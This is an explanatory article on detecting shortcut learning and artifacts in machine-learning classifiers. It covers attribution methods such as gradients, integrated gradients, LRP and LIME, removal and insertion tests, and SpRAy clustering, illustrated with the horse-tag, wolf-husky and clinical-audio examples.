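# Finding model biases and artifacts by inspecting inputs, and the data, labels and human judgement this requires

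## What an artifact is and how inspecting inputs can reveal it

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are machine-learning models, which learn their rules from many labelled examples instead of having them written by a person. A learned rule can give correct answers for a reason unrelated to the task. For instance, a model may classify a picture as "horse" because of a photographer's tag in the corner. The tag is then an *artifact*, a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is irrelevant to the task. In one family of techniques for finding artifacts, software marks parts of inputs, or ranks or groups whole inputs, and a person inspects the result.

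### Why an artifact lowers the training loss

Training starts from pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its correct class. The model $f_\theta$ has adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters, and outputs a probability for each class. A loss function $\ell$ turns each output into a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average penalty small:

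$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Any feature of $x_i$ that helps predict $y_i$ can lower $L$, even if a person wouldn't accept it as a reason for the label. This is because nothing in the formula refers to what a horse is.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well a pneumonia-detection model trained in one hospital system works in another. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the model did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that a particular hospital places on its scans, and it combined this with how common pneumonia was there to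 make its predictions.

Suppose half the training scans come from a hospital where 30% of scans show pneumonia, and half from one where 2% do. A model that ignores the image can do no better than predict the pooled probability of 16% for every scan, which gives an average log loss of about 0.44 (using natural logarithms). A model that uses only the token to identify the hospital, and predicts 30% or 2% accordingly, lowers the loss to about 0.35 without learning anything about lungs.

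*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, collects several explanations of why models often rely on an artifact like the token when they could use the lungs. Training tends to favour whichever pattern is easier to learn. The artifact may also be the cleaner signal when the relevant features are noisy. And a very large model can memorise the few training samples that lack the artifact, so training on them no longer pushes it towards the intended features.

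### Why test accuracy can miss the fault

Developers usually check a trained model by measuring its accuracy on a test set, which contains samples not used in training. They normally get this set by splitting one collection at random, so the training and test samples come from the same distribution. Test accuracy can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on an artifact, because the random split puts the artifact in both sets.

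In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify these pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules also work on a test set with the same arrangement, so a high score on that set can't show which rule the network learned. The network did well on this test set, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, which showed that it had used position. They add that a convolutional network, which is designed to detect the same local patterns all over an image, could not have learned this rule. The rule a model learns therefore depends on its design as well as its data.

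The tagged horses come from a real benchmark, PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of everyday photographs. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used it to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older image classifier that condenses the statistics of many small image patches into a single description. They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks the pictures that contain a class above those that do not. The deep network scored far higher on sheep, 74.04% against 49.58%, but only slightly higher on horses, 81.60% against 80.45%. For horses, the Fisher vector model relied on a source tag, which appears in about one fifth of the horse pictures according to Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude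 that it had learned horses about as well as the deep network.

A test set that breaks the correlation would have shown this at once, but to build one, somebody must first think of the feature to vary. Randomising the position of the stars is easy once somebody suspects that position matters. For a collection of several thousand photographs, there is no short list of features to check, and inspecting the inputs is one way to get such a list.

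### The horse Hans and the vocabulary of the field

This kind of success is usually named after Clever Hans, a horse that a Mr. von Osten exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof, even for strangers when his master was absent. A commission of thirteen men looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed Hans cards with numerals on them, sometimes letting the questioner know the number and sometimes not (Pfungst, 1911, *Clever Hans*). Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. To narrow down the cause, Pfungst also tested Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not.

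The cue was a slight movement of the questioner's head. The questioner bent forward a little after posing the problem, and Hans began to tap. When the count was right, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says the horse read facial expressions, which is not what Pfungst describes.) Pfungst could get any number he liked by making the movements deliberately, or get a wrong answer by suppressing them. Spectators who had watched correct performances for months could not tell whether Hans was counting or following a cue, because the questioner knew the answer every time.

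*Clever Hans behaviour* in a model is a correct prediction made for the wrong reason. It relies on a *spurious correlation* between an artifact and a label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines the term relative to a task. Some input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, even if it is perfect. The survey's running example is a classifier that must separate waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds do live near water, so the correlation between a watery background and the label also holds outside the dataset, but it is spurious because the task is to classify by the bird itself. If the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's beak the spurious one. Other spurious correlations exist only in the dataset. For example,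 if one photographer who signs every picture happened to supply all the waterbirds, the signature would correlate with the waterbird label.

*Bias* is a more ambiguous term. In *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023) criticise their field for mostly treating bias as a synonym for unfairness and forgetting its older meaning, systematic error, which, unlike random error, does not shrink with a larger sample. For artifacts, the relevant sense is a narrower version of the older one: a model's systematic reliance on an artifact or some other unintended feature. Such bias may be unfair to someone, as when a hiring model favours men, but it need not be, as with the horse tags. Because bias in this sense is a property of the model and an artifact is a property of the data, the same tag can bias one model and not another.

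Geirhos and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ. The term therefore describes what the model does with an artifact. Many authors also call the artifact itself a *confounder*. In the study of causes, where the word comes from, a confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate. In the bird example, that would be the bird's own characteristics, which determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to. The watery background, which machine-learning papers would call the confounder, is one of the two effects.

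### The procedure the methods share

Methods that inspect inputs use quite different techniques, but most follow the same steps, as the horse tags illustrate. An investigator first chooses samples, here the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC. The full dataset has 9,963 images, and Lapuschkin and colleagues observe that people typically never look through them all.

The next step is to compute something about each sample. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed an *attribution map*, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the prediction. When drawn over the picture in colour, the map is called a heatmap. For certain horse pictures, the deep network's map was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map was brightest on the lower left corner, where the tag was. Other methods compute a ranking instead. They can rank images by how strongly each one activates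 some part of the model, or training examples by their estimated influence on a prediction.

Reading maps one by one is slow, so many methods group them. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, clusters the maps of many samples to find the different ways a model makes decisions. It found four kinds of horse picture for the Fisher vector model. The model relied on the horse and rider in the first kind, on wooden hurdles and other riding surroundings in the second, and on the tag in the last two, which differed in whether the pictures were upright or wide.

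A person then has to judge the groups. Hurdles and tags are both separate from the horse, and clustering can't determine whether relying on one is worse than relying on the other. Bach and colleagues consider rail tracks sensible evidence for a train, but a few pages later they treat water under a boat as a sign that the model has failed to recognise the boat. Both judgements are defensible, but they depend on expectations about where the model will have to work, which can't be read from a heatmap.

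Finally, the investigator tests the suspicion by changing the input. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, which markedly weakened the Fisher vector model's decision but barely changed the deep network's. They also pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector model had classified correctly, and its answer switched from "car" to "horse". This step provides most of the evidence, much as Pfungst's deliberate head movements did. The switch is hard to explain unless the model was using the tag, so it is stronger evidence than a bright corner on a map, which only gives a reason to suspect the tag.

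### Starting from inputs or from internal units

The alternative is to start inside the model. A neural network consists of many small computing units, or neurons, each of which responds more strongly to some inputs than to others, and an investigator can study what a single neuron responds to. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) describes the contrast as one between local explanations, which account for the decision on one input, and global explanations, which try to establish what a component of the model does across all inputs.

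Inspecting a model's units overlaps with inspecting inputs, because the most common way to find out what a unit responds to is to look at inputs that activate it. An investigator can have an optimisation procedure synthesise an image that strongly activates the unit, which needs no data set, or search a data set for the samples that activate it most. For example, Bykov and colleagues take the output unit for "Siberian husky" in a network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and sort validation images by the unit's response. The highest-scoring images show several dogs and belong to the class "dogsled". Images with snowy backgrounds also score high, which suggests a possible spurious correlation.

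### What "labelled data" can mean

Claims about how much data these methods need are easy to misread because "labelled data" can mean at least four things, some much harder to obtain than others.

*Class labels* are the answers that the model is trained to give, and an ordinary classifier's training set already includes them. An *artifact label* marks whether a sample contains a particular artifact, such as whether a photograph carries the tag. The class label and artifact label together form a *group label*. The bird example has four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. Group labels make it easy to check for a bias by comparing accuracy between groups. But someone can only assign them after thinking of the artifact, so they can't be used to find an artifact that nobody has thought of.

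*Outlined regions* show where something is in an image. PASCAL VOC comes with bounding boxes, rectangles drawn around each object, and Bach and colleagues used them to measure how far a model relies on surroundings. If $R_p$ is the attribution score of pixel $p$, and $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the sets of pixels inside and outside the box, their ratio is

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q \in P_{\text{out}}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p \in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}.$$

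A high value means much of the evidence lies outside the object. They admit the measure is rough, because a box around an aeroplane at take-off also contains a lot of sky. The measure also doesn't show whether the surroundings are a legitimate clue.

The fourth kind is a *set of example concepts*, such as a few dozen images of stripes, or of snow, which an investigator collects to check whether something inside the model responds to that concept. The set need not come from the training data, but the investigator has to guess which concepts are worth collecting.

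These distinctions matter for a claim that Bykov and colleagues made in the June 2022 version of their abstract, which introduced DORA as a way to examine a model's units without a data set. They wrote that existing methods for uncovering artifacts search for them in the input data, which requires both an available data set and human intervention. How demanding these requirements are depends on what the terms mean. "A data set" could be a folder of unlabelled photographs or a collection in which somebody has marked every tag, and "human intervention" could be a look at four clusters or weeks of annotation. The sentence does not appear in the 2023 workshop abstract of *DORA* or in the abstract of the peer-reviewed version. But in the peer-reviewed paper they still object that SpRAy needs a substantial amount of human supervision, so they seem to hold the same view even though they removed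 the sentence.

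## Reading attribution maps one input at a time

The heatmaps that exposed the horse tags came from one of several attribution methods. They measure different things, so a tag that stands out on one method's map can be missing from another's map of the same picture. Four common methods are the plain gradient, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and LIME. Each needs only a trained model, one input and the class to explain, with no artifact labels or outlined regions.

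### A score with a known answer

Suppose a model computes its score for "horse" from two measurements, each of which is 1 when the feature is in the picture and 0 when it isn't:

$$f = 2 \times \text{hoof} + 5 \times \text{tag}.$$

The *gradient* of $f$ lists how fast the score changes with each input, here 2 for the hoof and 5 for the tag. Multiplying each rate by the input's value gives that input's contribution to this score. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* calls linear models transparent for this reason.

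| Picture | Score | Gradient (hoof, tag) | Gradient times input (hoof, tag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoof and tag | 7 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Hoof, no tag | 2 | 2, 5 | 2, 0 |

On the picture without a tag, gradient times input assigns the tag a score of 0, which is correct because an absent tag contributes nothing. The plain gradient is still 5, because it measures how the output would change if the tag measurement rose. For a linear model, an investigator can therefore use the gradient to discover the dependence on tags without any tagged pictures.

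This doesn't carry over to deep networks, whose gradient changes from one input to the next. Suppose the model has a unit that responds only when the tag measurement passes a threshold:

$$f = 2 \times \text{hoof} + 10 \times \max(0,\ \text{tag} - 0.5).$$

The two pictures still score 7 and 2. But on the clean picture, a slight rise in the tag measurement now has no effect, so the gradient for the tag is 0 and the map doesn't show that a tag would add 5 points. Deep networks contain many units of this kind. In a real photograph, the tag is also a pattern spread over hundreds of pixels. The gradient at one corner pixel measures the effect of making that pixel slightly brighter, which may not resemble the effect of adding a whole tag there.

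### Gradients in a deep network

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the linear case as their starting point. Near a given image $I_0$, they approximated the score $S_c$ of class $c$ by a linear function:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Their map shows the largest absolute value of $w$ across the colour channels of each pixel. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to get gradients. A small change to a bright pixel would alter the score a lot. Because the map drops the sign, a bright tag might be evidence for "horse" or against it.

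The gradient can also miss a feature that is present. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the output depends only on $x$. Similarly, if a tag has raised a network's score to the point where it levels off, the gradient on the tag may be almost 0.

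Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black image. The method fades the picture in from the baseline in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

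In the threshold example, the gradient for the tag is 0 during the first half of the fade and 10 during the second half. The average is 5, so the tag gets a score of 5 and the hoof gets 2. (Gradient times input would have given the tag 10.) The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called *completeness*, which can be used to check the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of $F(x) - F(x')$, and they advise using more if it is further off.

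The choice of baseline can hide artifacts. A pixel that equals its baseline value gets a score of exactly 0, because the first factor in the formula is 0. With a black baseline, a plain black border around a medical scan therefore scores 0, however much the model depends on it.

Integrated gradients has a strong theoretical justification. Sundararajan and colleagues list properties that an attribution method should have, such as giving identical maps to two networks that compute the same function. They also show that among methods that follow a path from baseline to input, only the straight path treats interchangeable inputs alike. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Some of these choices are conventions. If a score equals the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3,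 integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while a method that averages over the possible orders of adding the inputs gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". A model that needs both a hoof and a tag before it answers "horse" would raise the same problem.

The method can still reveal artifacts. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, and found that the model associated the word "charles" with yes/no questions.

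### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the network's internal activations as well as its output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output score, call it the relevance of the output neuron, and share it out among the neurons that fed into it. They repeat this layer by layer until they reach the pixels. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ik}$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, it contributed $a_i w_{ik}$ to that neuron during the prediction. LRP hands the relevance $R_k$ back in the same proportions:

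$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k .$$

Suppose two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8. They receive 6 and 2. In the threshold example, the output's relevance of 7 splits into 2 for the hoof and 5 for the threshold unit, which passes all 5 to the tag. On the clean picture the threshold unit is inactive, so the tag receives 0. No relevance appears or disappears on the way, and so the pixel scores add up to the output:

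$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)} .$$

A positive score means that the pixel counted in favour of the class, and a negative score means that it counted against it.

This conservation property alone does not determine the map. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves relevance but gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count against it. The basic rule also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions cancel and the denominator approaches zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* therefore adds a constant to the denominator in some layers and uses a different rule in others. Sundararajan and colleagues make the more basic objection that LRP can give different maps for two networks that produce the same output for every input,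 so part of the map may reflect how the network happens to be wired.

The signs of the relevance scores help in recognising artifacts. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a classifier to tell smiling from non-smiling faces after adding a watermark that was usually bolder on the smiling ones. In some maps of smiling faces, the watermark had strong positive relevance and the mouth had almost none. For one unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the mouth counted towards the correct answer and the watermark counted against it. A map of absolute values would have highlighted both regions without showing that they had opposite effects.

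An investigator who already suspects a region of the image can also measure its share of the relevance. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) resampled a set of celebrity photographs to strengthen the correlation between neckties and smiling. They then drew a rectangle around the area where people wear neckties and divided the summed relevance of the pixels inside it by the total for the whole picture. Averaged over 128 images, their maps showed strong negative relevance on the neckties of smiling people, so the model was using the tie as evidence against a smile. The measure works only for features that fit roughly into a rectangle, and someone has to decide where to draw it.

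### Fitting a simple model to altered copies

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the picture into *super-pixels*, connected patches of similar colour. They make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of super-pixels greyed out, and record the probability that the model gives to the class for each copy. They then fit a linear model $g$ that predicts these probabilities from which super-pixels are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original:

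$$\min_g \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its list of visible and greyed-out patches, and $D$ measures the distance from the original $x$. To keep the explanation readable, $g$ may use only a few patches, ten in the paper's picture examples. A patch's weight in $g$ estimates how much the probability rises when the patch is visible instead of grey, for copies close to this picture. If the model's behaviour isn't close to linear even there, the weights can be wrong, although a poor fit gives some warning. The method was also slow, taking around ten minutes per picture for a large image network in 2016.

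For text, LIME removes words instead of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. "Posting", which comes from the message headers, was among the words with the highest weights. It appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### The wolf and husky experiment

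The best-known demonstration of LIME used a deliberately planted artifact. The researchers chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an existing image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

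Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten test predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

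| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but some of it may come from seeing the pictures and answering the questions a second time, because the experiment had no comparison group that did this without the explanations. The pictures were also unusually helpful, since both errors pointed to the snow, and nearly half the students had mentioned it before seeing any explanation. The result shows that maps can make a dominant artifact obvious to trained people who are looking at the right ten pictures. Discovering an unknown artifact in a large collection is much harder.

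### Removing or inserting the suspected feature

A bright region on an attribution map can come from the model or from the method that drew the map. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that some attribution methods produce plausible maps even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Investigators therefore follow a map with a test that changes the input.

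The simplest test removes the suspected feature and measures the change in the output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. However, a grey square over a tag is itself a shape that may never have appeared in the training data, so the score could fall because of the square rather than the missing tag. Kang and colleagues call this *missingness bias*.

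Their own method avoids the grey square by using a property of vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence of *tokens*. Such a network accepts sequences of different lengths, so a token can simply be left out. Kang and colleagues use a model that divides a picture into 196 tokens. They delete each in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls:

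$$\tau_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}.$$

They then compute the ratio $\mu$ from the horse study, which compares the outside of the object's bounding box with the inside, but use these measured effects instead of heatmap scores. A second index divides the largest influence outside the box by the largest inside. This index is better at catching a small watermark, whose effect would otherwise be diluted by hundreds of unimportant background tokens. A value above 1 on either index means the surroundings had more influence than the object.

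On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that how a model was trained strongly affected how much it relied on an object's surroundings, even among models with the same architecture. For some classes, several models depended on cues outside the object in many of the images, and watermarks were a common cause. They acknowledge that a second object or an inconsistent label can also produce a high index. Deleting one token at a time can also understate the importance of a cue that spans several tokens. If a watermark covers four tokens and the model can recognise it from any three, each deletion has little effect and the watermark looks unimportant.

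When the available pictures lack the feature, the natural test is to insert it. In the threshold example, the gradient on the picture without the tag is 0, but switching the tag from 0 to 1 raises the score by 5. Pasting the horse tag onto the photograph of a Ferrari worked the same way. An insertion makes the whole change at once, so a flat stretch in the score near the starting point can't hide the feature's effect. But the investigator must already have a tag to paste and put it where it would normally appear in the model's inputs.

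### Showing the suspected feature alone

An investigator can also remove everything that should matter from the input and check whether a model can still predict the label. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, did this for recordings used to train medical classifiers. They followed up an earlier result on the Pitt corpus, where classifiers detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of recordings.

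They used software to detect and remove the speech from five collections of clinical recordings, then joined the remaining silences. They trained the same type of classifier on these silences, on the first second of each recording and on the full recording, each time with and without noise reduction, and tested it on speakers who were not in the training data. The table gives their results with wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech network that was one of three methods they used to turn sound into features. The figures are weighted F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

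| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Silence only | Silence after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

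The evidence is strongest for TORGO and UCLASS, where silence was slightly more predictive than the full recording and became much less predictive after noise reduction. We would expect this if the classifiers relied on the sound of the room or the microphone. All the speakers in UCLASS stutter, so its classifier predicted the recording site, not a diagnosis. Its score shows only that silence can identify a site, which would become an artifact in any collection where patients and healthy speakers were recorded in different places.

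The depression result is weaker than it looks. Of the 275 people in that collection, 209 were not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66 at those proportions. Silence may match the full recording on the depression data partly because neither is very informative. The test groups were also small, with a fifth of TORGO's 15 speakers amounting to three people. With another feature set, the silence score for MDVR-KCL rose from 0.52 to 0.87 after noise reduction, which is hard to explain except by chance or some effect of the processing.

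Jouaiti and Ma also combined attribution with a removal test. For TORGO, they computed Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over the different orders in which features could be added. Measures of loudness, which depend on factors such as distance to the microphone, had the highest values. They then equalised the loudness of all the recordings. The silence-only score went from 0.90 to 0.92, whereas it should have fallen if loudness had been the whole shortcut. The classifier found other information in the silence, so the attributions had identified only one of several usable cues.

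Jouaiti and Ma trained a new classifier for each condition, so their results show that the silences contain predictive information, but not that a classifier trained on full recordings uses it. They note that the study doesn't show that all the performance is spurious and doesn't identify the exact source of the cues. To find out what a particular model relies on, an investigator would have to keep that model fixed and give it altered recordings. Jouaiti and Ma cite a study of chest X-rays that came closer to this, in which covering the lungs made no difference to how well certain models classified COVID-19.

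### What a single map leaves out

An attribution map scores places in the input, so it cannot distinguish features that occupy the same place. If the horse's body is bright on the map, the model may be using its shape, its brown colour or the texture of its coat. Delzer and Bender note that the problem is worst for features that extend over the whole picture, such as a background texture and a colour cast, because their scores fall on the same pixels. Passing relevance back only through selected channels (groups of neurons that each detect one kind of pattern) partly solves this by giving separate maps for, say, the mouth and the watermark, but somebody then has to work out what each channel detects.

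Attribution maps can miss diffuse features even when no other feature overlaps with them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Greying out one super-pixel leaves the rest of the picture sepia, so the map doesn't attribute the prediction to any patch. Blur would be just as hard to attribute to a patch. An investigator who suspects such a feature can sharpen the picture or change its colours and compare the predictions, but is unlikely to have suspected it because of the map.

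A map also describes only one prediction, and a model can use sound evidence on one picture and an artifact on the next. Delzer and Bender warn that valid-looking maps don't rule out reliance on an artifact, because many inputs don't contain it. The horse tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures, so someone who read ten random maps of them would have had an 11% chance of seeing no tag. For an artifact in one picture out of a hundred, that chance is 90%, and a reader would need about 300 maps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected picture.

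Choosing which maps to read carefully reduces the work. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a procedure that picks a few explanations that together cover the features that matter in the most inputs. It worked for text, where the same word recurs in many documents. They left open how to apply it to images, because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another. One way to avoid this problem is to cluster the maps.

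## Clustering attribution maps across a data set

If a model relies on a watermark, its attribution maps for the watermarked pictures should resemble one another. SpRAy clusters the maps of a whole class to find such resemblances. It needs a trained model and samples with class labels, but no artifact labels.

### From maps to clusters

Lapuschkin and colleagues computed their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. They then shrank each map to a 20 by 20 grid by summing the relevance in each cell, which made the maps the same size and the analysis faster. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave similar results.

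After this step each map is a list of 400 numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the maps are. SpRAy links each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } j, \text{ or } j \text{ among those of } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k = \log n$ for $n$ samples, which gives about six neighbours for 500 maps if the logarithm is natural.

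The links form a network, and the next task is to find out whether it falls into separate pieces. The *graph Laplacian* provides a way to count them. If $W$ is the table of all the $w_{ij}$, and $D$ is a diagonal table that holds each map's number of links, then

$$L = D - W, \qquad v^\top L v = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2 .$$

Here $v$ assigns one number to each map. The sum is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. When the network has separate pieces, each piece can have its own number, so there are as many independent solutions as pieces. An eigenvector of $L$ is a list of numbers that $L$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The solutions are the eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces.

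Real maps rarely separate so cleanly. Suppose there are four maps, with a link of strength 1 between A and B and another between C and D. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between B and C changes them to 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. Only one eigenvalue is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second, called the *eigengap*, still indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.095 has values of 1 and 0.9 for A and B, and −0.9 and −1 for C and D, so splitting the maps by sign recovers the groups.

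For real maps, SpRAy uses the entries of the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as new coordinates for each map. These coordinates are the map's *spectral embedding*, and an ordinary clustering algorithm then groups the maps by them. To compare classes of different sizes, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$. They also plotted the maps in two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar items close together, so that a person could see the clusters and look at the pictures in them.

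The eigengap disappears when groups overlap too much. Lapuschkin and colleagues showed this with four artificial groups of numbers centred on 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group, four eigenvalues were exactly zero. At 0.4 the gap was still clear, but at 0.8 it no longer indicated the number of groups.

Very small groups cause a different problem. If an artifact appears in five pictures and each map has six neighbours, each of the five maps must link to at least two maps outside the group, so the five can't form a separate piece, however similar they are.

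### Horse tags and padded aeroplanes

For the Fisher vector model's horse maps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. This is how SpRAy arrived at the four kinds of horse picture described earlier. Lapuschkin and colleagues also clustered the deep network's maps and the pictures themselves. In both cases the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single connected group. The pictures were arranged by layout and colour, and a small tag has little effect on either. The tag formed clusters only in the maps of the model that used it. (A related method called GEBI clusters maps together with their images.)

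Another method that doesn't need maps looks for unusual samples in the network's internal activations. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tested this by putting a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a training set. They then ranked the aeroplane pictures by how far their activations stood out along the direction of greatest variation, but this was barely better than chance at identifying the patched ones. The same method worked perfectly when they put the patch on pictures from other classes and relabelled them as aeroplanes, as an attacker might. Those pictures, of frogs for example, differ from the other aeroplane pictures in more than the patch. Anders and colleagues report no SpRAy result for these pictures, so the experiment shows that this alternative is weak, but not that clustering maps would have done better.

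The horse pictures also show that a model can be more accurate on pictures containing an object without relying on that object. Both models recognised horses more often in pictures with hurdles, but the deep network's maps were bright on the horses and riders and didn't form a cluster around the hurdles. The pictures with hurdles showed the horses from the front in mid-jump, a view that was easy for that network to recognise.

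SpRAy's most informative finding in this study was an artifact in the deep network, which had looked like the sounder of the two models. For aeroplanes, the network's maps had several large eigengaps, and the maps in one small cluster were bright along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the missing strips at those edges by repeating the border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for an aeroplane.

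To check this, they filled the strips in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, every replacement lowered the average aeroplane score, and random noise lowered it most. On pictures of other things, sky-blue strips raised the aeroplane score. The effect was larger for wide pictures, with strips at the top and bottom, than for upright ones, with strips at the sides. This fits the explanation, since a camera pointed at the sky usually captures plain blue at the top and bottom.

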